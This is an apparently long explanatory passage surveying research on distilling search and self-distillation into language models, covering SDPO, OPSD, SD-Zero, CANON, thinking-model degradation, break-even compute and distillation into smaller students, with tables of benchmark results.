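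In a shorter run on LiveCodeBench, giving the teacher both error messages and the student's own correct answers worked better than giving it either alone. The student scored 48.3% with both, 42.6% with only correct answers, and 39.9% with only error messages. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the score from 48.3% to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to repeat the attempt. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful revisions reached 42.7% and required twice as many generated answers. However, SDPO depends on a model that can use feedback. It did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B and only slightly better on the smallest Qwen3 models.

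Hübotter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one problem at a time, updating its weights after each batch of 16 attempts. On the nine hardest problems from the earlier comparison, this method found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for fresh samples. For most of these problems, the teacher could not write a correct program at the start, even when given the feedback. Evidently it could still identify some wrong steps, and the corrections added up over many updates.

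OPSD needs a solution to every training problem. Zhao and colleagues used solutions written by a more powerful model, so the student's gains draw on that model's work even though the teacher is a copy of the student. Fine-tuning directly on the same solutions made all three Qwen3 models worse, which they attribute to the solutions' terse style. Style also caused trouble in OPSD, where the teacher and student disagreed more about connecting words than about mathematics, so the researchers capped how much any one token could contribute to the loss. OPSD used one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. The gains are smaller for stronger models and after allowing for how the scores were chosen. The table gives OPSD's score after 100 steps and GRPO's best score at any point. At 100 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model had improved by only 0.2 points.

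SD-Zero starts with the least information, a verdict of right or wrong. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved its AIME 2024 accuracy by only 1.1 points when it revised its first attempt using the verdict, so He and colleagues began with a separate training phase. The model rewrote its own attempts, prompted with a phrase to start over if the attempt was wrong or to rephrase it if it was right. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 6,000 revisions that reached the correct answer. This raised the gain from revising to 5.0 points and the average score on the eight tests from 49.8% to 57.6%. Self-distillation added the last 2.7 points and halved the length of the answers. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from training on filtered revisions, and self-distillation without that first phase achieved little.

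### A teacher that has read the majority's solution

All three methods need a test, a solution or a known answer. CANON, the method in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026), uses the model's own majority vote instead. It draws 32 samples per question and finds the most common answer. From the samples with that answer, it picks the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability and shows it to a frozen copy of the model as a correct solution. The student then trains for one pass on all 32 samples, including those with other answers.

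The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 83 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition easier than AIME, without using the answers. The table gives the average accuracy of a single sample. The AMC column covers the training problems, and the other columns cover tests the model did not train on.

| Training | Known answers used | GPU-hours | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
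| None | – | 0 | 66.0 | 32.5 | 30.1 | 43.9 |
| Fine-tuning, filtered by vote | no | 1.4 | 66.5 | 32.5 | 29.3 | 44.2 |
| TTRL | no | 8.1 | 70.3 | 36.7 | 31.3 | 45.0 |
| CANON | no | 1.2 | 76.5 | 39.5 | 32.6 | 48.9 |
| Fine-tuning, filtered by known answers | yes | 0.9 | 70.0 | 37.0 | 31.2 | 44.9 |
| GRPO, 60 steps | yes | 6.4 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 31.8 | 45.4 |
| GRPO, 180 steps | yes | 19.2 | 79.6 | 39.7 | 30.4 | 47.6 |
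| CANON's method with a correct solution | yes | 1.2 | 76.9 | 40.4 | 31.6 | 49.9 |

CANON did better than TTRL with about a seventh of the compute. GRPO with known answers eventually scored 3.1 points higher than CANON on the training problems, a difference that could be due to chance, and had no overall advantage on the other tests. The 1.2 hours in the last row exclude the time spent finding correct solutions, which took up to 512 samples per problem. The gains on new problems are less certain than they appear in the table. On 29 problems from AIME 2026, which the model could not have seen in its original training, CANON raised single-sample accuracy only from 36.1% to 37.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

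Gkountouras and colleagues then varied what the teacher saw. Showing it a meaningless placeholder gave 66.6% on AMC, almost the same as no training. Showing it only the majority's final answer gave 69.5%, and the solution to a different problem gave 69.9%. The full solution to the right problem gave 76.5%. About a third of the improvement therefore requires no reasoning about the problem, and the rest comes from the worked steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions reached only 67.4%, so the method depends on the probabilities the teacher assigns at each point in the student's own answers.

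Training also led the model to solve problems it had previously failed. The share of AMC problems with at least one correct answer in 32 samples rose from 85.5% to 90.4%. The model solved four new problems and still solved every problem it had solved before. On AIME 2025, the share rose from 46.7% to 63.3% after training on those problems. There was no gain on GPQA, where the model solved 15 new questions but no longer solved 16 others.

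Some problems count as unsolved only because of unlucky sampling, so the researchers checked ten unsolved AMC problems with a second set of samples from the untrained model. All 320 attempts failed, which puts the model's average success rate below about 1%. After training, 2.5% of attempts succeeded. The improvement looks real, but training may have made very rare successes more common rather than enabling the model to solve problems it previously couldn't. The improvement presumably came from training on the other problems. The solutions shown for these ten are unlikely to have helped, because when a model almost never finds the right answer, its majority answer is almost certainly wrong.

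A majority vote can do damage when it is confident but wrong. Gkountouras and colleagues grouped 1,493 results from several models and tests by the state of the vote before training, counting a vote as confident if the leading answer had at least half of the samples.

| Majority answer before training | Results | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, not confident | 239 | +21.5 points |
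| Right, confident | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, not confident | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, confident | 41 | −3.0 |

Confident errors made up under 3% of the results, so they barely affected the average. The share would be higher on tests where the model has firm misconceptions. On GPQA, where the untrained model's majority vote was right only 62.1% of the time, training on correct solutions instead of the majority's raised the score from 54.6% to 62.5%.

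Repeating CANON did little to improve accuracy. With new samples and an updated teacher, a second round raised the AMC score from 76.5% to 77.4%, and a third lowered it to 76.4%. Three separate runs of the first round differed by 0.7 points, so the drop is barely larger than chance variation. In a second experiment, with a larger set of training problems, another round lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41.7% to 38.8%.

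### Models that reason at length can get worse

These successes mostly involve models that answer fairly directly. *Thinking models* first write a long trace in which they try ideas, check them and abandon those that fail. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), Kaur, Ri and three colleagues, all of whom had worked on SD-Zero, tested whether the training also helps thinking models. They gave the teacher full reference solutions, as in OPSD, and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the HMMT competition.

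| Thinking model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The harm appeared at high token limits. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they wrote shorter answers than the originals and lost their advantage or fell behind.

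Training limited the student's answers to 4,096 tokens, which might have made it lose the ability to write longer ones. Kaur and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, using the larger Qwen3-8B as the teacher and keeping the same limit. When the teacher was given only the question, the student improved from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher was also given the solution, the student fell to 35.0%. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the whole solution. The limit cannot explain these differences, because it was the same in every case.

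Their explanation is that a teacher that has read the solution has less reason to hesitate at the forks described earlier, where several continuations are reasonable. In one trace that reached the correct answer, the student changed course with the word "but". The teacher with the solution gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. In another trace, which ended in a wrong answer, the teacher also gave "But wait" a lower probability, at a point where a second look might have helped. Training on such signals teaches the student to hesitate less even though, unlike the teacher, it has no solution to rely on. After training with the better-informed Qwen3-8B teacher, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. With the uninformed teacher, the rate hardly changed.

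Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar diagnosis in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They found drops of up to 40% in mathematical performance and traced them to models expressing less uncertainty, which did the most harm on unfamiliar problems. But not every "wait" is useful. In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a GRPO-trained model wrote "Wait" 25 times before giving a wrong answer, while the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in a response one-seventh as long. Kaur and colleagues also caution that they have shown a consistent pattern, not a cause. Nobody has yet tested, for instance, whether restoring the expressions of uncertainty would restore the accuracy.

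Zhao and colleagues had reported that OPSD improved Qwen3-1.7B by 5.4 points on the same three competitions where Kaur and colleagues found a loss of 6.4. Much of the conflict probably arises because Zhao and colleagues switched off the student's thinking mode while it wrote its training answers, then switched it on again for the tests. When Kaur and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-4B, OPSD no longer lowered accuracy, which barely moved from 59.1% to 59.0%. That agrees with the 0.2-point gain that Zhao and colleagues measured for the same model after 100 steps. The gain on the 1.7-billion-parameter model remains unexplained. Training that model with thinking switched off, under Kaur and colleagues' other settings, would show whether the gain can be reproduced.

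## How much of the gain a single answer keeps, and when it pays

Distillation replaces a search that costs compute on every question with a one-off expense. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the search's benefit survives in a single answer, and on how many questions the model will go on to answer. The *retained gain* measures how much survives:

retained gain = (distilled score − original score) / (amplified score − original score)

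The distilled and original models are each scored on a single sample. The share of the gain that the student retains depends on the search chosen for comparison. The student in the opening example rose from 20% to 60%, which is 52% of the gain from sixteen samples. Four samples would have raised the original model's score only to 59%, so the student's 40-point gain would have been 103% of that search's 39-point gain.

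### Two experiments at a fixed model size

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, searched over a model's weights instead of its answers. They made 5,000 copies of a Qwen2.5 model, changed each copy's weights slightly at random, tested the copies on training problems and kept the best 50. These 50 copies then voted on every new question, so each answer took 50 times as much compute. To avoid the extra compute, the researchers had the copies write 25,000 solutions to 500 training questions, then fine-tuned the original model on the hard cases, where more than half of eight trial answers were wrong.

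In *Verify, Act, Distill*, Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026) used SmolVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. At each planning step, the model proposed eight sequences of movements. A verifier trained to give higher scores to movements close to those recorded in successful runs scored the proposals, and the robot carried out their weighted average. After the robot had attempted a task ten times, the researchers trained a small add-on to the model's weights on the averaged movements from the successful attempts. They then tested the model on the same task from new starting conditions, with one proposal per step and no verifier.

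| Experiment | Original | Distilled | Amplified | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 58.8% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 84.3% | 87.1% | 62% |
| Robot, all 40 tasks | 54.1% | 70.6% | 76.4% | 74% |
| Robot, the ten "Spatial" tasks | 57.6% | 81.8% | 80.6% | 105% |
| Robot, the ten "Object" tasks | 80.4% | 88.0% | 94.4% | 54% |
| Robot, after longer initial training | 83.2% | 86.2% | 90.4% | 42% |
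| Same robot model, altered conditions | 20.7% | 24.5% | 24.7% | 95% |

When the search adds little, small errors in the scores change the ratio a lot. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so chance can easily move a score by a point. One point is 6% of the available gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but 14% for the 3-billion one, so the difference between 91% and 62% is weak evidence that larger models retain less. The 95% in the last row is even less reliable, because the whole gain was four points. In 66 of those 140 tasks, the robot never succeeded in ten attempts, so the researchers had nothing to train on and left the model unchanged.

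The language-model and robot figures also measure different things. Gan and Isola's student had to answer new questions, while each robot add-on only had to repeat one task from a new starting position. The language-model search used 50 altered models, and the robot search used eight proposals from a single model.

A high ratio does not show that the student learned what the search discovered. When Hiratsuka and colleagues trained the robot model only on its own successful attempts, without the verifier, it reached 63.7%. That is 43% of the gain from the search, so more than half of what the student retained was available without the verifier. For the language models, part of the gain came from putting answers in the right format. Gan and Isola examined a similar ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models and found that 19.0 points of its score came from questions the original model had answered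 correctly in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong. The original model scored only about 56% in that analysis, so the grading was evidently stricter than in the distillation experiment, where the proportions may differ.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Some of the highest ratios come from an older experiment, *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). Yu, Xu and colleagues took four methods in which Llama-2-70B-chat wrote intermediate text before answering, and trained the same model to give the final response without that text. Rephrase and Respond restates the question before answering. System 2 Attention rewrites the question to remove biased or irrelevant material. Branch-Solve-Merge, used here to judge which of two responses is better, lists criteria, scores the responses on each one separately and averages the scores. Chain of thought writes out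 the reasoning step by step.

| Method | Task | Original | Distilled | Amplified | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond | Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 98.0% | 44.5% | 469% |
| Rephrase and Respond | Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 93% |
| System 2 Attention | Trivia with a biased prompt | 51.6% | 81.3% | 76.0% | 122% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | Agreeing with human judges | 32.0% | 58.4% | 49.1% | 154% |
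| Chain of thought | GSM8K | 7.6% | 7.1% | 52.8% | about zero |

The 469% partly reflects how the gain was calculated. The amplified score of 44.5% is for one run of the method, but the researchers took the training answers from a majority vote over eight runs and dropped questions without a majority. Without that filter, the student still reached 87.5%. Training on the model's own direct answers, filtered by the same kind of vote, gave 69.5%, which exceeds the amplified score. Evidently the model could do the task, but unreliably, and a small set of examples of one narrow exercise was enough to fix that.

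Even without such a mismatch, a student can match or beat its teacher because it learns from many questions, as Lee and Liang's models did.

The ratio isn't meaningful when the search lowers accuracy. On 50 trivia questions without a biased prompt, System 2 Attention lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 69.3%, yet the student scored 78.6%.

### What resists compression into a direct answer

The successful students described earlier drew fewer samples but still wrote out their reasoning. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues trained a student on 7,461 questions paired only with final answers. It wrote about 18 tokens, where chain of thought had used 270, and scored 7%. Only 57% of the training answers were correct, but that cannot explain the low score, since a student that imitated its teacher faithfully would have scored above 50%.

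A more likely reason is that arithmetic problems need several steps, each using the result of the one before. A language model computes each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. When it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in later passes, so a long solution allows far more consecutive steps than a short answer.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) connects this limit to complexity theory. One example is Rule 110, a pattern of cells in which eight fixed rules determine each row from the row above. Finding a cell in a distant row generally requires working through the rows in order, even with extra processors. If some efficiently solvable problems cannot be split into parallel parts, as most complexity theorists believe, then a network of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot solve every case of a problem like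 Rule 110 in one pass. This argument concerns the hardest cases, and Liu and colleagues note that a parallel shortcut may handle most cases that arise in practice or give a good enough approximate answer.

This helps explain why repeated sampling is easier to distil than reasoning. Best-of-16 runs sixteen attempts in parallel, and each has no more consecutive steps than one full answer. A student that writes an answer of the same length therefore has room for every step in the winning sample, though it still has to learn which solution to write. Branch-Solve-Merge is also mostly parallel because it scores the criteria separately, and the student replaced about 2,100 tokens of this work with four.

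Even when a network could do the steps internally, it may not learn to do so from training. In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle in which the answer is the product of certain inputs, each +1 or −1, and the model must learn which inputs to multiply. When the training data include the intermediate products, each step depends on only two earlier values, but if a step is omitted, the model must learn how four values combine. They prove that, in a simplified one-layer model, the useful part of the training signal shrinks as m⁻ʳ, where m is the length of the text and r is the number of values that must combine. The number of examples needed grows roughly as m²⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾. With m = 100, going from two values to four weakens the signal 10,000-fold and multiplies the examples needed by about 100 million.

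The coin-flip task is a small version of this puzzle, since the answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. With few flips, the model has little information to combine at once, which is consistent with the 93% retained on this task. Other questions allow a shortcut, even if a person might write down many steps. For example, a model can go from "Louvre" to "Europe" by association, without first naming Paris and France.

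Later methods mostly shorten the reasoning steps rather than eliminate them. They replace written steps with *latent* ones, which the model keeps as lists of numbers instead of words. Li and colleagues trained each latent step to match the written step it replaced, which restores the missing signal. Their model answered 54.4 times faster than one that wrote out its reasoning, with comparable accuracy. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined a latent-reasoning model called CODI and found the correct intermediate values inside it when the chain of steps was short. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that compression works well for smooth logical transitions but loses exact mathematical values.

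*Zooming without Zooming* (2026) proposes a rule for systems that make several model calls. If the result of each call forms part of the final answer, the model has to produce it anyway, and separate calls can save time. If the results only help the model reach its answer, as in a debate or a vote, training can make the separate calls unnecessary. DeepSeek-R1, one of the paper's examples, learned to reflect on its own work without separate calls, but it still writes out its reflections step by step.

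### The break-even point

*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) gives the basic calculation:

break-even number of questions = one-off cost / saving per question

Suppose training takes as much compute as generating a million single answers, and replaces sixteen samples with one. Each question then saves fifteen answers, so the savings equal the compute used for training after about 67,000 questions, not counting the compute for checking. A service that receives a thousand questions a day would get there in about two months, and one that receives a million a day in less than two hours.

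The one-off compute can be much lower. Drawing sixteen samples for each of 10,000 training problems means generating 160,000 answers. Training on a solution takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so going through 10,000 kept solutions three times adds the equivalent of about 90,000 answers. The student saves that total of 250,000 after roughly 17,000 questions, though failed training runs and testing would raise the total. In Gan and Isola's experiment, the student saves 49 answers per question. Even if they had trained twice on all 25,000 solutions, distillation would have saved more compute than it used within 4,000 questions. That estimate excludes the search for the 50 copies, which the voting system also needs.

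These figures assume that the student is as good as the search it replaces. The student in the opening example solves 60% of problems, about the same as four samples with a perfect checker. Compared with that search, it saves three answers per question instead of fifteen. If training takes as much compute as generating a million answers, the student has to answer 333,000 questions to save that much.

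The saving is also smaller if the search takes extra samples only for questions that need them. *ParaTempo* (2026) lists several methods that adjust the number of samples to the question's difficulty or the model's confidence. The table always counts training as a million answers and assumes the student needs one sample per question.

| Search that the student replaces | Average samples per question | Break-even |
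|---|---|---|
| 16 samples for every question | 16 | 67,000 questions |
| 4 for every question, 12 more for the hardest 10% | 5.2 | 238,000 |
| 16 for the hardest 10%, 1 for the rest | 2.5 | 667,000 |
| 16 for the hardest 1%, 1 for the rest | 1.15 | 6.7 million |

The last two rows apply only if the developer knows in advance which questions are hard. Using four samples to find out is more realistic but takes more compute. If the student still fails on the hard questions, the developer has to keep using search on them. Training then saves almost nothing if those were the only questions that used extra samples.

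Deciding how many samples each question needs also takes compute, but the amount can be small. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that took about 30 million tokens to fit. It saved 2,150 tokens per question compared with the best fixed number of samples, so it broke even after about 14,000 questions. A similar controller for revisions broke even after about 20,000 questions.

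The search method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) generates 8.84 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. One pass of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with eight samples per training question generates eight times as many. Counting only generation, one pass therefore uses less compute than search once users have asked roughly as many questions as the training set contains. Including weight updates on all eight samples would raise that threshold to about four times the size of the training set. Training usually takes more than one pass, which would raise it further.

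A developer also has to reach the break-even point before the task changes. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that a search can switch to a new verifier without retraining the model that generates the answers. A distilled model may need another round of training, and the developer would then have to reach a new break-even point.

### Choosing a model size for repeated sampling

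A developer who intends to keep sampling repeatedly can plan for it before training the model. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues derived in 2022 and which is named after their model. For a fixed amount of training compute, it recommends about 20 training tokens per *parameter* (individual weight). *Overtraining* means training a smaller model on far more tokens than the rule recommends. This uses training compute less efficiently but produces a model that takes less compute to run.

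Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added repeated sampling to the calculation. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and k samples per question, they approximate training compute as 6ND and inference compute, per token of answer length, as 2Nk. With both fixed, halving the model's size allows twice as many training tokens and twice as many samples. They score by pass@k, which assumes a perfect selector, and do not count the work of checking answers.

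They fitted their formulas to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. At equal budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best one trained by the Chinchilla rule on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, the model trained by the rule had 455 million parameters, and the budget allowed it about two samples, which gave 27.3% coverage. The same budget allowed an overtrained model with 37 million parameters 27 samples, which gave 49.9%. By the compute formula, this smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. On some other tasks, both kinds of model almost always failed. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, coverage was 0.07% for the model trained by the rule and 0.14% for the overtrained one.

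If these trends hold for larger models, a developer who plans to sample repeatedly should train a smaller model for longer. Roberts and colleagues have not yet tested this recommendation on models above a billion parameters. It also depends heavily on having a perfect selector. Someone who wants the missing word in a new passage cannot tell which of 27 guesses is right, and a weak selector could eliminate the small model's advantage.

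Developers already overtrain small models so that each answer takes less compute. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives the example of Qwen2-0.5B, which trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the Chinchilla recommendation. The supply of useful text limits how much developers can overtrain.

If the search will be distilled, k falls to one, so extra samples no longer compensate for a weaker model. Overtrained models are also harder to fine-tune. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three of the tasks, small overtrained models still performed better, but the recommended amount of overtraining was lower. After fine-tuning on the answers to SciQ, another set of science questions, the best overtrained model had 66.8% coverage, compared with 57.6% for the best model trained by the Chinchilla rule.

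## Moving the gain into a smaller model

Most of the students described so far were the same size as the models that generated their training data, so they saved compute only by drawing fewer samples. A smaller student also uses less compute per sample, but its teacher is then usually a different, stronger model. Developers mainly train smaller students either by fine-tuning them on teacher answers that passed a filter or by having the teacher score every token of the students' own answers.

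### Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers

The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a 671-billion-parameter model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. To make training data for smaller models, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew several answers per question from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It checked some answers with fixed rules and used another model to compare others with known solutions. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other tasks. The mathematics examples averaged 6,100 tokens, and the full dataset contained about 4.3 billion tokens.

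DeepSeek then fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on the file, with no reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024, one sample | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 13.4 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
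| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on competition mathematics but did much worse than GPT-4o on science and programming. The students still gained a lot from repeated sampling. On a test of 30 problems, a vote over 64 answers from the 7-billion-parameter student did better than one answer from R1, though only by about one problem.

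The 32-billion-parameter student needs far less memory than R1 but not much less compute per token, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. The 7-billion-parameter student saves both memory and compute.

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn as much from reinforcement learning alone as from distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. The trained model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6% and 57.2%. Earlier attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters had not meaningfully improved AIME scores, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

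Distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning is sometimes much smaller. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's result with a similar one from the French company Mistral. Averaged over several tests, distillation beat reinforcement learning by 13.1 points at DeepSeek (71.55 against 58.45) but by only 1.8 at Mistral (60.71 against 58.91). The two companies used different teachers, students and training recipes, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Neither comparison includes the compute used to train the teacher.

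Developers can also use both methods in turn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for JustRL-1.5B, which another group made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest student. The training raised the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a small model a lot after it has learned to reason from a larger one.

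### Mistakes that compound

A student trained on the teacher's answers learns to predict each token from the teacher's preceding text. When it answers a question by itself, it predicts from its own text, including its mistakes. After a mistake that the teacher would never make, the student is in a situation its training did not cover, which makes further mistakes more likely.

Suppose the student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making such a mistake at each token. In a 6,000-token answer, it makes at least one 45% of the time. If it never recovers, it spends an average of about 1,500 tokens per answer off course. If it recovers within 20 tokens, the average is at most 12. Doubling the answer's length more than triples the average without recovery but only doubles it with recovery, so recovery matters most for long reasoning.

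On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, including what it writes after making a mistake. As in self-distillation, the loss is the KL divergence D(S‖T) between the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities, summed over the student's answer. The only difference is the teacher, which is a stronger model with no extra information instead of a better-informed copy of the student.

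A common shortcut looks only at the token yₜ that the student actually wrote and gives it the reward

rₜ = ln T(yₜ) − ln S(yₜ)

If the student gave the token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 0.6%, the reward is −4.6. If the student gave it 30% and the teacher gives it 60%, the reward is +0.7. The average reward at a position, taken over the student's draws, is exactly minus the KL divergence there, so maximising the reward minimises the divergence.

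*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but a 4-billion-parameter student treated it as ordinary arithmetic. A 235-billion-parameter teacher heavily penalised the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

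### The Qwen3 result and its replication

In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that on-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the GPU-hours. Their student model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from the same kind of starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800.

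Thinking Machines Lab tried to replicate this with Qwen3-8B-Base. It first fine-tuned the model on 400,000 problems with answers written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, which brought it to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, then raised it to 70%. The lab estimated from the trend that continued fine-tuning would reach 70% at about two million problems.

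| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's compute (10²⁰ operations) | Student's compute (10²⁰ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 400,000 problems | 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Continuing to 2 million | about 70% (extrapolated) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation instead | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The lab concludes that on-policy distillation takes 9 times less compute if the teacher's written answers already exist, and 30 times less if the compute for writing them is included.

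Both figures exclude the compute for the first 400,000 problems, which either route requires. Adding it to both sides reduces the saving to between 3.4 and 4.4 times. The comparison also excludes the teacher's training and relies on a fine-tuning run that the lab never carried out. The teacher in the final stage was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model whose compute the table counts. The experiment therefore shows a base model catching up with a fully trained model of the same size, which is easier than fitting a large model's ability into a small one. The Qwen team's GPU-hours also exclude the initial fine-tuning and the teacher's training.

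In another experiment, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, where reinforcement learning had needed 70, and the lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. Distillation still depended on the reinforcement learning run, which produced the teacher. The lab interprets the result to mean that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, and that copying the strategy afterwards takes little compute.

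The student roughly matched the teacher's accuracy on AIME 2024 after 20 training steps on a single calculus problem, with 256 answers per step. It could hardly have learned the content of competition mathematics from one limit problem, so it must have picked up a general way of working through problems.

Several developers now use the method. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) names the 2026 reports on the Chinese models MiMo and GLM-5 as examples, and Lambert's list, mentioned earlier, adds DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

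### Students too small for long reasoning

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on answers to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. The first comparison used two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that wrote short solutions and one that wrote long solutions with more checking and reconsidering. The second used teachers with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average percentage accuracy on five tests.

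| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, and larger ones learned more from long solutions. The teacher's size had a weaker effect. Only the two smallest Qwen students did worse with the larger teacher, and the difference was less than a point for the 1.5-billion-parameter student. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9% when trained on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short ones, which was better than with either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later studies that also found that small students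 had trouble learning from long solutions and sometimes gained little from the strongest teacher.

These thresholds can shift. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 28.9% on AIME after training on long solutions, but it had about a hundred times as many examples. Li, Yue and colleagues also found that a small model specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size. A small student may therefore need more prior training and more examples before long reasoning helps it.

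Distillation is difficult partly because style is easier to copy than substance. The tokens whose ranking changed most during the fine-tuning were mainly ones like "wait", "But" and "Let". A student can learn to write "wait" at plausible moments without learning to find errors. Thinking Machines Lab, citing Gudibande and colleagues (2023), warns that a student can pick up its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. Developers can't detect this from the student's own probabilities, so they have to test its answers.

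### Apple's scaling laws

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the same problem at an earlier stage of training. Working mostly at Apple, they had students learn to match a teacher's probabilities on ordinary web text. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The researchers measured each model's *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. In simplified form, their law is

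student's loss = L_T + g · (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᶜ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B and the exponents are fitted constants. The factor g grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, so the student gets better at first but worse beyond some point. This is known as the *capacity gap*. The effect depends on the teacher's loss relative to the loss the student could reach by ordinary training. The teacher's size matters only through its loss. The full law predicted students' losses to within about 1%.

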